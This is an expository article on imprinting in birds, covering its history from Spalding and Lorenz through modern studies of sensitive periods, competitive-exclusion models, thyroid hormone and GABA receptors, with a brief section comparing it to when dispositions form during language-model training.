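# Filial and sexual imprinting: how inborn drives become attached to learned objects, and what this suggests about when goals attach in AI training

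## What imprinting is and why its timing matters

Imprinting is early learning in which a young animal learns to direct its social behaviour at one object, or one kind of object, that it has met. The object is normally a parent in nature, but in the laboratory it is often a red box. If a domestic chick hatches in the dark and then spends about an hour in front of a rotating box lit from within, it will run towards the box and try to snuggle up to it. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes the soft twitters that chicks give when they are close to such an object, and the shrill calls that start when someone takes it away. Given a choice between the box and something unfamiliar, the chick goes to the box. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that 15 minutes with a box of this kind leaves a preference that lasts for at least two days.

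In filial imprinting, a drive the chick already has at hatching becomes attached to an object it has to learn, and this happens within a limited time.

The drive is present before the chick has anything to be attached to. *Imprinting and Attachment* (Bateson, 2017) describes how a newly hatched chick or duckling, taken out of a dark incubator, soon begins to shuffle about with its neck stretched out, peeping loudly. It behaves much like a bird that has lost its mother, although it has never seen one. When it is shown something conspicuous, it turns towards the object and stops calling. Birds in this state will even work to see such an object. In an experiment that Bateson ran with a colleague in the 1960s, inexperienced chicks and ducklings quickly learned to press a pedal for the reward of switching on a flashing, rotating light.

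A chick hatches without knowing what its mother, or the box, looks like. Learning this takes a while because the back view of a hen can't be worked out from the front view. Through experience, the chick forms a learned representation, a pattern in the brain that stands for the object. Binding is the process by which the drive attaches to that representation. The chick will approach almost anything conspicuous until binding, after which it seeks the box and avoids strange things.

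Chicks and ducklings normally imprint within the first few days after hatching. Most biologists now call this time a sensitive period, meaning a stretch of life in which a given experience has more lasting influence than it has earlier or later. Such a period begins and ends gradually. The older term, critical period, implies sharp boundaries and no lasting effect from the same experience outside them. A chick past the end of a critical period could not become attached to a new object, but a chick past the end of a sensitive period might, given enough exposure. Bolhuis rejected the idea of a strict critical period for filial attachments because chicks and ducklings had become attached to new objects when experimenters forced them to stay close.

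### Filial and sexual imprinting

The chick and its box are an example of filial imprinting, which Bolhuis defines as the process by which a young animal's social behaviour "becomes limited to a particular object or class of objects". By this definition, a chick that runs after things more vigorously than it did yesterday has not imprinted unless it also prefers some of them to others.

Sexual imprinting is early learning of the features by which an animal later chooses a mate. A male raised by foster parents of another species may court members of that species once he matures. A filial preference can form within hours and shows at once, while a sexual preference depends on experience over a longer period, some of it after filial imprinting has ended, and appears only when the animal is old enough to court. Rewards also seem to matter differently. Filial imprinting happens without food or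 warmth as a reward, but Bolhuis notes that the amount of social contact with a foster parent can affect how strong a sexual preference becomes.

Bateson gives an evolutionary reason for the difference. Adult birds of many species attack young that are not their own, so a chick needs to recognise its own parent as an individual. An adult looking for a mate needs to recognise a type of bird, one that resembles its close kin but not too closely.

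Biologists have learned most of this from precocial birds, such as chickens, ducks and geese, whose young can walk soon after hatching. Altricial young, such as those of blackbirds and finches, also form filial attachments, but they hatch helpless and stay in the nest, so experimenters can't easily measure how closely they follow something. In *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues sorted 192 published experiments and found that 71 dealt with filial imprinting in precocial birds, more than with any other combination of process and animal.

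The same review bears on a dispute about whether imprinting is a single process. Biologists have applied the word to salmon that return to their home waters and to young animals that learn what to eat or which predators to avoid, as well as to chicks and courting birds. In each case, an early exposure leaves a lasting preference without obvious reward, but the processes may or may not share a mechanism. Chamberlain and colleagues could not tell because the experimental methods varied too much. Only 18% of the filial experiments exposed the young to live animals, against 88% of the sexual ones, so a difference in results might come from the biology or from the set-up. A finding about chicks imprinting on boxes therefore may not hold for a finch choosing a mate. Genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from, is unrelated.

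### The gosling and the curlew

Species differ greatly in how much they rely on learning. The classic example comes from the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, in *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), an English summary of his work. When a greylag gosling first comes into the light, it looks up and gives its greeting call to almost any sound or movement. If the thing that moved then goes away, the gosling follows it. Lorenz's goslings followed him, and he repeats reports of goslings that followed boats after someone had driven off their parents.

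Lorenz wrote that curlew chicks, unlike goslings, would only try to escape from their keeper, even when they had hatched artificially and had never seen another living creature. According to him, a curlew hatches with an inborn pattern of its own species that is too detailed for a human to match, while a gosling hatches with only a rough outline and learns the rest from whatever it meets first.

The mallard falls somewhere in between. Lorenz found that mallard ducklings ran away from a Muscovy duck that had hatched them, yet accepted a white domestic duck, which looks even less like a mallard. He guessed that they were responding to the mallard call, which domestic ducks have kept. So he quacked to seven ducklings while they dried under a heater. They followed him as closely as they would have followed their mother, as long as he kept quacking. Whenever he stopped for long, they gave the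 peeping call of lost ducklings.

These are a naturalist's observations, with no control groups and few numbers, and the boat cases are too weak to base a theory on. But they do explain why timing matters so much for the gosling. An animal with a vague inborn outline could attach itself to almost anything. Lorenz argued that a narrow window makes up for the vagueness, because the gosling is ready to attach at a moment when, in the wild, the moving and calling thing beside it will nearly always be its parent. If that moment shifts, or a person is beside the nest, the same mechanism produces a goose that follows people. Lorenz held that the bond, once formed, was permanent, but later experiments revised that claim.

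Even species that will imprint on many kinds of objects start with preferences for certain stimuli. These preferences, called predispositions, do not depend on having seen the stimuli before. Chicks have several, which makes it harder to measure what they have learned.

### Measuring a preference

In the standard experiment, eggs hatch in darkness so that the chicks see nothing they could become attached to, because they will learn even the pattern on the walls of their pen. When the chicks are about a day old, the experimenter shows each one a conspicuous object, typically for an hour or two, and then returns it to the dark. Later, the experimenter gives the chick a choice between the familiar object and a new one. Many laboratories put the chick in a running wheel, where it can run towards an object without reaching it, and measure its approach by counting the wheel's turns.

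From that count researchers work out a preference score:

preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) ÷ (total approach to both objects)

Suppose a chick makes 80 units of approach in the test, 60 of them towards the familiar object. Its score is 100 × 60 ÷ 80, or 75. Scores range from 0, for a chick that approaches only the new object, to 100, for one that approaches only the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and by convention a chick that approaches neither object also scores 50. The score deliberately ignores how active the chick is, because a general tendency to run is not evidence of attachment. A sluggish chick that makes 6 of its 8 units towards the familiar object therefore also scores 75.

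The number means little, however, unless the two test objects are about equally attractive to a chick that has seen neither. Bolhuis gives the example of an experiment by Bateson and Jaeckel, who exposed some chicks to a flashing red light and others to a yellow one. Both groups came to prefer their own colour, but the preference was stronger in the red group. Untrained chicks slightly preferred red.

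As an invented example, suppose untrained chicks direct 60% of their approach at red and 40% at yellow, and training adds 15 points to either colour. Chicks trained on red will then score 75, and chicks trained on yellow 55. An experimenter who trained only the red group and took 50 as the starting point would attribute 25 points to learning instead of 15. If half the chicks are trained on each colour, averaging the two groups cancels the colour bias and gives 65, which is 15 points above no preference.

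McCabe recommends choosing two objects that chicks imprint on about equally well and checking this by training chicks on each, as his group did with a red box and a blue cylinder. Another method is to find which object a chick likes less, train it on that one, and see whether the preference reverses. In one experiment of this kind, the chicks' mean score for the training object rose from 39.8 before exposure to 73.0 after two one-hour sessions, which a bias towards the other object cannot explain.

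Bolhuis points to several less careful studies of whether chicks imprint on sounds, in which every bird heard the same training sound. In one, that sound included the clucks of a broody hen, and the alternative in the test was the twittering of chicks. The birds followed the clucks more, but they might have done so without any training.

Two attachments can look equally strong in a choice test but differ in how well they hold up against later experience. McCabe describes chicks that spent either 15 or 60 minutes with their object on the first day. When nothing else intervened, the two groups had similar scores on the second day. Spending time with the other object before the test weakened the chicks' original preference, but less so after the longer first exposure.

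### The question for language models

AI researchers have become interested in similar questions about when an attachment forms and how well it lasts. Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over an enormous quantity of writing. Many developers then continue training on a smaller, selected body of text, which is called midtraining. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to make the model behave as an assistant. Somewhere in this sequence the model acquires dispositions, or tendencies that show up across many situations, such as deferring to the user or avoiding harm. Some researchers would call the more persistent ones goals. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, want to know at which stage lasting dispositions form and what in the training material determines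 their content.

They also want to know whether later training can replace these dispositions. Models often go through further training after their developers have finished with them. Much of this is benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and is not aimed at changing the model's values, as when a company adapts a model to its own customer-service records. If dispositions form early and hold, the choice of pretraining text matters a great deal, and an unwanted tendency may survive attempts to train it out. If later training replaces them easily, developers can correct a bad disposition late, but benign fine-tuning may also erase a good one. One weakness of the comparison with imprinting is that a chick is already searching when it hatches, while a network normally enters pretraining with randomly set parameters and no evident counterpart to that search. Experiments on networks are needed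 to find out whether anything comes to act as a drive during training, and when.

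## From Spalding to Lorenz, 1873 to 1937: the claim of a permanent bond

The claim that an early attachment is permanent comes from Lorenz. Douglas Spalding, a British naturalist, ran the first experiments on such attachments sixty years earlier, though his aim was to settle a dispute among psychologists about whether animals have to learn to judge distance and direction. *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902), a reprint of his February 1873 magazine article, describes work on more than fifty chicks.

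Spalding took eggs that twenty chicks had just begun to chip, removed a piece of each shell, and pulled a small hood with an elastic neckband over each chick's head before it had opened its eyes. After one to three days he took the hoods off, usually on a table covered with white paper and a few insects, and timed and recorded every movement. Within 2 to 15 minutes the chicks were pecking at specks and insects and never missed by more than a hair's breadth, so they had not needed practice to see where things were.

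Spalding's article covers imprinting as a side observation. He noticed that chicks will follow any moving thing as soon as they can walk, and that by sight alone they are no more inclined to follow a hen than a duck or a person. Chicks that he had let follow him from the start ran after him, and onlookers thought he had some occult power over them. The chicks responded more selectively to sound. Nine chicks hatched in a dark flannel bag, and he then placed them nine or ten feet from a box with a hen hidden inside. All nine set off towards her call, which they had never heard before.

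Spalding kept three chicks hooded for longer, until they were nearly four days old. When he uncovered them, they fled from him. Each one beat against the window like a wild bird, and one squeezed into a corner behind some books and cowered. A day earlier, he wrote, they would have run to him. Since they had seen nothing in the meantime, he attributed the change to something that had developed inside them.

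Spalding also described a ten-day-old chick that he could not return to its mother. The hen followed it and tried to entice it, but it kept running to the house or to any person in sight, even though someone beat it back with a small branch dozens of times. It was put under the hen at night but left her again in the morning.

These cases suggest that the readiness to attach ends, but they don't show why. The three hooded chicks were older than the others and had also spent longer in the dark, so age alone may not explain their panic. Spalding reported only how they reacted to him, and a chick that ran from a man might still have settled with a hen. The ten-day-old may have lost the ability to respond to the hen's call, as he believed, or it may already have attached itself to people and had no interest in a hen. He admitted that his notes on this point were thin.

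### Heinroth's goslings

Nobody followed this up for decades. Oskar Heinroth, who worked at the Berlin zoo, found the same phenomenon while keeping geese. Later work usually dates his long paper on the behaviour of ducks and geese, Heinroth (1910), *Beiträge zur Biologie, namentlich Ethologie und Psychologie der Anatiden*, to 1911. In an obituary included in a 1990 reprint, Lorenz recalled that Heinroth had made the discovery before he was old enough for school. When a person rears domestic goslings from the egg, the goslings follow that person and direct at them everything else they would normally direct at their parents. Heinroth used such tame birds to watch the details of goose society up close.

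The obituary gives no counts, and it is a pupil's tribute to his teacher. But it adds to Spalding's evidence, because his chicks might only have been chasing whatever moved, while Heinroth's goslings treated a human fully as a parent. Otto Koenig, who introduced the reprint, reports that Lorenz named Heinroth as the discoverer of imprinting in a speech at his own eightieth-birthday celebration, though Spalding has the earlier claim.

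### The companion and the innate schema

Lorenz contributed a theory, which he set out in *Der Kumpan in der Umwelt des Vogels* ("The Companion in the Bird's World", 1935). The paper filled 209 pages of a German ornithological journal, in two parts. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023), in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*, reconstruct its origins from his letters to the journal's editor. Lorenz warned the editor that he could hardly shorten it, because its persuasive power lay in the observations, and without them only "a dull theoretical cabbage" would remain. A full English translation did not appear until 1970, so English readers relied on the summary that Lorenz wrote in 1937.

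A *Kumpan* is a companion for one activity, such as hunting or drinking, with no deeper tie. Lorenz took the idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and used it to describe how one bird figures in the life of another. In his example, a mother mallard hears the distress call of a Muscovy duckling and rushes to defend it as if it were her own. When the rescued duckling tries to join her brood, she attacks it and may kill it. The call, which hardly differs between species of duck, triggers her defence. Her tolerance depends on the pattern of the duckling's down, which does differ. The mother therefore has two separate reactions rather than one response to the duckling as a whole. Normally both are directed at the same animal only because her own ducklings have both the right call and the right down.

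On this view, each reaction has an innate schema, a sensitivity to the small set of stimuli that triggers it. Lorenz compared the schema to a lock and the stimuli to its key. The key has to be simple but unlikely to turn up by accident. His tame jackdaws attacked him whenever he gripped one in his hand, and also when he walked past carrying a wet black bathing suit. Anything black, glistening and dangling would provoke the attack, and in the wild such an object is nearly always a jackdaw in trouble.

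Imprinting fills in whatever the schema leaves out. Lorenz compared this to medieval artists drawing the creatures of the zodiac around the fixed positions of the stars, with more freedom when there were fewer stars. Because each drive has its own schema, an unnatural upbringing can attach different drives to different objects. One of his jackdaws kept company with hooded crows, courted humans and cared for a young jackdaw. His hand-reared greylags followed him on land and in the Danube, but ignored him as soon as they took off after another goose, because following in flight depends on a grey-and-black wing pattern that a human can't imitate.

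Lorenz used the word imprinting only for learning which *kind* of animal belongs in a role. He considered learning to recognize an individual to be ordinary associative learning, in which an animal connects things it experiences together. A mallard mother, for example, learns to tell her own ducklings from others after six or seven weeks. Bolhuis also uses the word imprinting for attachment to an individual.

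### The comparison with an embryo

Lorenz looked to embryology for a model of imprinting. Hans Spemann and his school had moved pieces of tissue from one part of a frog embryo to another. Tissue moved early enough developed to suit its new surroundings, but tissue moved after a certain stage developed as it would have in its old position, producing a malformed animal. Embryologists call the influence of the surroundings "induction" and the fixing of the tissue's fate "determination".

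Spemann's cells also developed according to where they had been during the critical period if they were moved away and then put back. Although Lorenz did not spell it out, the same rule applied to birds predicts that a gosling that lives with one species, spends the critical period with a second, and then returns to the first should prefer the second for life, however short its stay with them.

Lorenz thought that imprinting, like determination, was confined to a definite phase of development and was irreversible. These two features were also his chief grounds for separating it from associative learning. The parallel adds no evidence that imprinting in birds has either feature, and Lorenz allowed that the parallel's importance was a matter of opinion. But it does offer a reason why the two features might go together. If attachment is a step in the growth of an organ, the bird cannot repeat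 that step after passing it.

### Four claims and what stood behind them

Lorenz's first claim was the critical period. He wrote that a young partridge fixes the object of its following within a few hours, starting as it dries off and ending before it can stand. Once a greylag gosling had greeted something, only "very forceful means" would make it follow anything else. That exception is hard to reconcile with a period that closes completely. The gosling may also resist a new object because it is already attached to another, rather than because the period has ended, and the same ambiguity applies to Spalding's ten-day-old chick. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep birds from seeing any object they could follow until different ages, give them all the same exposure, and test for a lasting preference afterwards. The American psychologist Eckhard Hess began measuring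 imprinting by age in the 1950s.

Lorenz's best case for irreversibility was a greylag gosling he reared in 1936. He kept it away from other geese for over a week, until he was sure it followed humans, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling soon used her for warmth in place of an electric heater, and for a fortnight it followed her as long as Lorenz was out of sight. Three times he walked near the pair for about a minute, and each time the gosling left the hen and followed him. When it needed less warming, it abandoned her and waited at the front door for a person to come out.

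The result is impressive, but it comes from one bird, and that bird did follow the turkey. Lorenz thought it did so deliberately, to warm up now and then, because it trailed her casually and never ran after her the way it ran after him. He had no second observer to check this judgement of how the gosling ran. "Irreversible" can also mean either that a bird never accepts a new object or that it accepts one but still prefers the old. A few of Lorenz's hand-reared birds did finally pair with their own species but dropped the mate whenever a human appeared, which counts against the first meaning and for the second. A proper test would keep the first object away entirely, expose the bird to the second for a long time, and then offer a choice. It would also need birds that met the two objects in the opposite order, in case goslings find people easier to follow than turkeys.

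Lorenz's third claim was that the bond needs no conventional reward, such as food or warmth. His best evidence is again the gosling. The turkey hen warmed it for two weeks and it still preferred people, although it had hardly followed a person in that time. If warmth made the bond, the gosling should have preferred the hen. But somebody had looked after the gosling during its first week, and Lorenz did not say what care it had received from the people it became attached to. To test the claim, an experimenter would need an object that gives the bird nothing except the sight or sound of itself. Even then, the sight might be rewarding. Bateson's pedal-pressing chicks make that a serious possibility, so a finding that birds attach without food or warmth would not show that they attach without any reward.

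In the last of the four claims, Lorenz held that early experience fixes the object of a bird's adult sexual behaviour long before it first courts. A pair of his greylag geese had hatched some Muscovy duck eggs. The family broke up early, and from their seventh week the young Muscovies had nothing more to do with greylags and lived normally among their own kind. Ten months later the only male among them came into breeding condition. He pursued greylags of both sexes and tried to mate with them.

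A single drake is weak evidence, and Lorenz had no Muscovy-reared drakes in the same surroundings to compare him with. The case also does not show when the preference became fixed, which could have been on the first day, in the sixth week or later. Finding out would require leaving groups of birds with foster parents for different lengths of time, then giving them choice tests at maturity. The same Muscovies also complicate the idea of one lasting bond. Their attachment to the geese as parents and companions dissolved within weeks, while the drake's sexual preference for geese lasted into adulthood.

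### The case for a separate kind of learning

Still, the drake is hard to explain as ordinary learning. Reward strengthens something an animal has done, and he had courted nothing while he lived with the geese. Lorenz saw that the associative account could still hold if ducklings already had some rudimentary form of sexual behaviour, an idea he said psychoanalysts would welcome but which he doubted. The drake also spent ten months among other Muscovies, which should have given ordinary learning enough time to correct the mistake. He courted geese in general rather than the two that had raised him, as though he had learned a category from two examples and kept it for a drive that had not yet appeared.

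If Lorenz was right, the drake learned the object first, and his sexual drive attached to it when that drive matured, most of a year later. A newly hatched chick, by contrast, already has the drive to follow when it learns what to follow.

Any one of these features might appear in ordinary learning. Some habits form without food, and some last for years. Lorenz's argument depends on the features occurring together, and the evidence for that came from very few birds. He wrote that whether to call imprinting a special sort of learning or something else was a purely conceptual dispute, but he advised against stretching the word "learning" to cover it, in case the word came to cover embryonic induction as well.

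### What later work could test

Stripped of the embryology, the papers of 1935 and 1937 leave a set of statements that experiments could contradict:

- A bird can acquire the object of its following only within a short period after hatching. An attachment that forms well outside that period, in a bird with no earlier one, would count against this.
- Once acquired, the object cannot be replaced. The weaker version allows a second attachment but predicts that the first will always win in a choice.
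- Food, warmth and contact play no part in forming the bond.
- Early companions determine whom the bird will court as an adult, and nothing that happens between leaving them and first courtship changes this.
- One process does both jobs, so that the stimuli which set off a chick's following also fix its later choice of mate.
- What the bird learns is a species and not an individual.
- Imprinting occurs only in birds.

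## From the 1950s: what opens and closes the sensitive period

Lorenz judged the timing of imprinting by watching birds he was rearing. To test it, Eckhard Hess needed ducklings of known age and an object that moved and sounded the same for every bird. He and A. O. Ramsay first fitted papier-mâché mallard decoys with off-centre wheels, which made them waddle, and loudspeakers that played a loop of tape. In Hess's imprinting apparatus, as described in the magazine Monitor on Psychology (2011), a motorised arm moved a model duck around a runway while the model gave out a recorded duck call or a person's imitation of one. Levers on the floor registered the duckling's steps, and at the end a trap door returned the bird to its box. Ducklings also followed coloured spheres, and they imprinted more strongly on blue spheres than on white ones.

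Bolhuis summarises Hess's best-known result, from 1959: the percentage of positive responses in ducklings rose gradually until about 15 hours after hatching, then declined to almost zero by 30 hours. Hess found much the same in chicks. Fabricius, who studied several species of wild duck in Finland, had already reported a peak at 12 hours and almost no imprinting after 24.

Hess took the curve as evidence of a critical period set by an internal clock. The ages behind such curves were less exact than they look. In the early work with Ramsay, nobody could watch the incubator during school hours or at night, so someone checked it every hour or two and judged a duckling's age by how dry it was. An error of that size could blur the peak but could hardly produce a 15-hour fall. As with Lorenz's gosling, the harder problem is separating age from experience, since the older ducklings may have had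 more time to get used to whatever was around them.

Hess also proposed a "law of effort", which held that a bird imprints more strongly the more effort it puts into following. Bateson and Jaeckel tested this in 1974 by comparing how much chicks approached an object during training with how strongly they preferred it afterwards. They found a correlation but thought it was too weak to support a law.

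Following may still contribute to learning. In 1966 Kovach and colleagues gave chicks a session with an object and later trained them, with food as the reward, to choose between it and a new one. Chicks that had approached the object in the first session learned faster than inexperienced chicks, but those that had stayed away from it did not, although they had presumably seen as much of it. Chicks that approach an object probably also look at it more closely, so attention could explain this result as well as effort could.

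### How the period opens

Newly hatched chicks and ducklings can't yet follow a moving object, so part of the rise in Hess's curve may come from birds getting better at walking. In 1961, Gottlieb reported evidence of an internal timetable: following depended on developmental age, counted from the start of embryonic development. Two ducklings that hatch at the same time can differ in developmental age if one spent longer in the egg. Landsberg later found that time since hatching also mattered, which leaves room for some effect of experience.

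Chicks that spend half an hour in plain white light before training imprint more readily, even though the light gives them nothing to become attached to. In *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, McCabe (2019) mentions the tentative explanation that the light activates the chick's visual pathways.

Aoki, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, tested chicks at 12, 18, 24 and 30 hours after hatching. Each chick was on a disc that turned as the chick walked toward a screen, carrying it back. The screen showed a yellow object for 12 seconds out of every 20. The object stood still for 4 seconds, turned to and fro with sounds for 6, then stood still for 2. Each chick had two sessions of 180 showings each.

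The researchers distinguished three steps in learning. At first a chick walks towards the object only while it moves. Later it sets off as soon as the object appears. Finally, it walks further for the yellow object than for a blue one when both are still and silent. Chicks trained at 12 and 18 hours mostly managed the first step, those trained at 24 hours reached the second, and those trained at 30 hours reached the third. The results don't fully follow this order, because the 24-hour chicks had significantly weaker final preferences than the 30-hour chicks, but the 18-hour chicks did not.

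These chicks learned best at the age when Hess's birds had almost stopped responding. The two experiments used different objects and training, so the age of peak learning seems to depend partly on the method. Bateson gives another reason to doubt that the period closes so early. In the wild, chicks and ducklings spend most of their first day under the hen and seem to pay her hardly any attention. They become much more active around her on the second day, or later if the weather is cold. If the period closed at 30 hours, a wild chick would have little time to learn what its mother looks like.

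### How learning could end it

Robert Hinde and Bateson preferred the term sensitive period. Bateson argued that maturation opens the period and that learning, rather than an internal clock, causes the later decline in imprinting. In his account, a young bird gets to know whatever is near it, which may be its mother, other chicks or the walls of its cage. Once it can tell these familiar things from strange ones, it avoids the strange ones, so it never spends long enough near a new object to become attached to it and shows no preference for it when tested later. Hess's older ducklings may still have been able to learn about the model duck but unwilling to go near it.

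The main alternative is that timidity grows by itself. In *Imprinting and Early Learning*, Sluckin accepts that this may be substantially true but doubts that Spalding had watched enough chicks to establish it. Fabricius had seen ducklings follow a moving object at one time and show fear of it at another. Hoffman, who explained imprinting as a kind of conditioning, also assumed that fear of new things increases whether or not the bird has an imprinting object. Spalding's three hooded chicks fit this view, since they had seen nothing for nearly four days and still fled from him.

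The two accounts can be tested on a bird that has had nothing to get used to, which should stay ready to imprint if learning ends the period but not if timidity grows by itself. In 1961 Moltz and Stettner reared ducklings in diffuse, patternless light, and the birds remained responsive to a conspicuous object for longer than usual, which favours the learning account. But young animals need visual stimulation for their sight to develop fully, so the patternless light may have slowed the ducklings' development, including any internal clock that controls timidity.

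Rearing a bird alone doesn't solve the problem either. Bateson showed in 1964 that chicks learn features of the pen they grow up in and later follow objects that resemble it. An isolated chick may therefore ignore a new object because it is already attached to the walls of its pen. Rearing the chick in darkness keeps it from learning what the pen looks like, but a bird kept in the dark for days may go without food and water, and its eyes may suffer, so it could respond poorly for reasons unrelated to a sensitive period.

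Other results show at least that the sensitive period does not end at a fixed age of 30 hours. Smith and Nott reported in 1970 that chicks could start following an object they could both see and hear as late as 10 days after hatching, and that they kept following it until at least day 28. They measured following, which is weaker evidence than a choice between two objects. Bateson suggests that being able to form a new attachment after forced contact could help young gulls in a colony, where a chick that has lost its parents might survive by getting other adults to feed it.

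In 1985 the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn suggested more specifically that the sensitive period concerns the link between a chick's learned representation of an object and the system that controls approach. Binding the two would become harder with age. He saw no evidence that older chicks lose the ability to form the representation itself.

### Competitive exclusion

From 1981 onwards, Bateson developed this idea into a simple model called competitive exclusion. The model divides the bird's brain into a recognition system with room for many objects and an executive system that controls behaviour and has room for few. Exposure to an object builds links from its representation to the executive system. Once one representation has captured part of the executive system, no other can capture that part. A chick could therefore recognise many things and still follow only one of them.

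An invented example shows how this could close the sensitive period without a clock. Suppose that an object captures half of the free capacity in each hour of exposure. After the first hour object A holds 0.5 of the total, after the second 0.75 and after the third 0.875. The experimenter then takes A away and shows the chick object B for three hours. B captures half of what remains in each hour, so it ends up with

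0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.11

B had the same exposure as A but captured only about an eighth as much capacity. If approach is proportional to captured capacity, the chick's preference score for A is 100 × 0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.109), or about 89.

More time with B makes little difference, because B can never hold more than the 0.125 that A left free. In this version, a first preference becomes permanent once A holds half the capacity, which takes one hour. After only half an hour, A holds about 0.29, and B would overtake it within an hour. The model reproduces Lorenz's irreversible bond without a critical period.

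But chicks reverse their preferences after several days with a second object, so the simple version must be wrong. In Bateson's full model, links weaken when the bird does not use them and can recover if it uses them again. To add this to the example, suppose that in each hour with B, A first loses an eighth of what it holds and B then captures half of what is free.

| Hours with B | A, permanent links | B, permanent links | A, weakening links | B, weakening links |
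|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

When links weaken, B overtakes A in the fifth hour, so an experimenter who stopped after one hour would wrongly conclude that the sensitive period had closed.

In the example, links weaken at a quarter of the rate at which they form. Bateson and Horn used a similar ratio in their 1994 computer model of imprinting, with strengthening four times as strong as weakening. McCabe describes an experiment that gives their choice some support. Chicks spent 120 minutes with object A, and some then spent 180 minutes with object B. Time with B reduced the chicks' preference for A over a third object they had never seen, presumably because their links to A had weakened. It reduced their preference for A over B by more, because links to B had also formed.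 The experimenters estimated a ratio of 4.3 to 1 from these differences. The estimate assumes that the model is a fair description of the brain, which nobody has fully tested.

In both versions of the example, nothing changes with age alone. A chick with nothing to look at therefore keeps its capacity free, and should imprint just as well on the fourth day as on the first.

### Thyroid hormone

In 2012, however, Shinji Yamaguchi and his colleagues in Japan found that chicks kept in darkness imprinted when trained within the first three days but not when trained on day 4. Aoki and colleagues note that the day 4 training lasted two hours and that the chicks had responded to the object.

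Yamaguchi's group came to this by searching for genes that become more active in the brain after an hour of imprinting training. One of the 18 they found codes for an enzyme that converts thyroxine, a thyroid hormone in the blood, into a more active form called T3. In chicks, T3 in the brain starts to rise about six days before hatching, peaks around hatching and returns to its background level five days later. Training raised T3 in the brain to 1.7 times the level in chicks kept in the dark or put in the training chamber without an object. When the researchers blocked the conversion, chicks imprinted poorly.

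When the researchers injected T3 half an hour before training, chicks that should have been too old to imprint acquired a strong preference on day 4 and even on day 6. Caffeine, testosterone, norepinephrine, serotonin and dopamine had no such effect on day 4, so T3 wasn't simply making the chicks more alert. It acted on learning during training and did not directly change the chicks' choices in the test.

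Hormone levels before hatching also affect imprinting. The review *Hatching the Cleidoic Egg* describes an experiment in which Kagami and colleagues injected eggs with drugs that suppress thyroid hormone about a week before hatching. After training on the first day, the treated chicks showed a weaker preference than untreated chicks. The drugs may have slowed brain development rather than removed a signal to start imprinting.

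A T3 injection just before training no longer worked on day 8 or day 10, but chicks that received T3 on day 1 or day 4 could still imprint on day 8. *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* therefore distinguishes an acute effect, which reopens the period after about 30 minutes, from a chronic one. According to McCabe's 2026 review, thyroid hormone cannot extend the period beyond about 10 days after hatching, so something else must help to close it. Yamaguchi's group suggested that myelin, the insulation that forms around nerve fibres, might fix the circuits in place, but did not test this.

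One of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Bateson's account, in which learning ends the sensitive period. Chicks that imprinted on one object on day 1 could learn a second one on day 4 without forgetting the first. Chicks kept in darkness over the same days could not learn on day 4. Early imprinting had therefore preserved the ability to learn. An injection of T3 on day 1 had the same effect without any visual experience. Both treatments also made chicks better at a different task on day 4, pecking at the right colour for a reward.

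The conflict is smaller if a chick's capacity to learn about new objects is separate from its willingness to approach them. Early learning, acting through the hormone, may preserve the capacity while reducing the willingness. The capacity would then be visible in experiments that get the chick to keep approaching the new object, but not in those where the chick is free to run away and shows only its reluctance.

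### A brake in the forebrain

T3 acts in the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a part of the chick forebrain that stores information about the imprinting object. In *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting Linked With Opening and Closing*, Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018) studied how this region changes as the sensitive period ends. GABA is a chemical that nerve cells use to inhibit one another, and it acts on two types of receptor, A and B. In the forebrains of dark-reared chicks, the gene for B receptors was more active on day 1, and the gene for A receptors was more active on day 5. The receptor proteins showed the same pattern.

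The researchers then injected drugs into the IMM and gave chicks two one-hour sessions with a rotating blue Lego block. They tested the chicks in a T-shaped maze with the blue block at one end and a brown one at the other, and scored imprinting as the time a chick spent near the blue block minus the time it spent near the brown one. On day 1, chicks imprinted less well if a drug blocked their B receptors or stimulated their A receptors. On day 4, chicks that would normally have been too old imprinted after a drug that stimulated B receptors, or after either of two drugs that blocked A receptors, without extra T3. Low doses of a drug that stimulated B receptors and one that blocked A receptors had no effect separately, but chicks imprinted when given both.

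These results suggest that A receptors inhibit imprinting and that B receptors counteract this inhibition. T3 seems to work through the same mechanism, because its effect on day 4 weakened when the researchers stimulated A receptors or blocked B receptors. However, while T3 on day 1 had been enough to make chicks imprintable on day 4, chicks given the GABA drugs alone on day 1 were no more imprintable on day 4 than untreated chicks.

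The control chicks had a needle inserted into the brain but no liquid injected, which is a weakness. It probably doesn't explain the findings, since other drugs injected in the same way on day 4 had no effect. The researchers also excluded any chick that made fewer than 500 approaches during training, so the day-4 controls failed to acquire a preference even though they ran towards the block many times. This is evidence against reluctance as the whole explanation, and further evidence against the law of effort. But in their 2022 experiment with the disc, Aoki and colleagues found that dark-reared chicks on day 4 approached a moving object less than younger chicks did, so both willingness to approach and learning seem to decline.

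Older experiments with anaesthetics are harder to interpret. McCabe's 2019 review reports that chicks given a mixture of ketamine and xylazine on the day of hatching could imprint on a model jungle fowl on day 8, while chicks given salt water could not. A drug that blocks the NMDA receptor, which chicks need for imprinting, had the same effect. The drugs may have prevented early learning and so left the period open, as Bateson's account would predict, but they could equally have delayed brain maturation. The result also might not hold for an object such as a box, because chicks have an inborn liking for objects that look like a hen.

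### How much is clock and how much is experience

In a chick raised by its mother, the sensitive period probably closes mostly because of experience. The chick can form a firm preference within hours and avoids strangers from then on, days before the changes in its receptors are complete. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* describes imprinting as a self-terminating process whose sensitive period lasts a few days longer when no suitable object is available.

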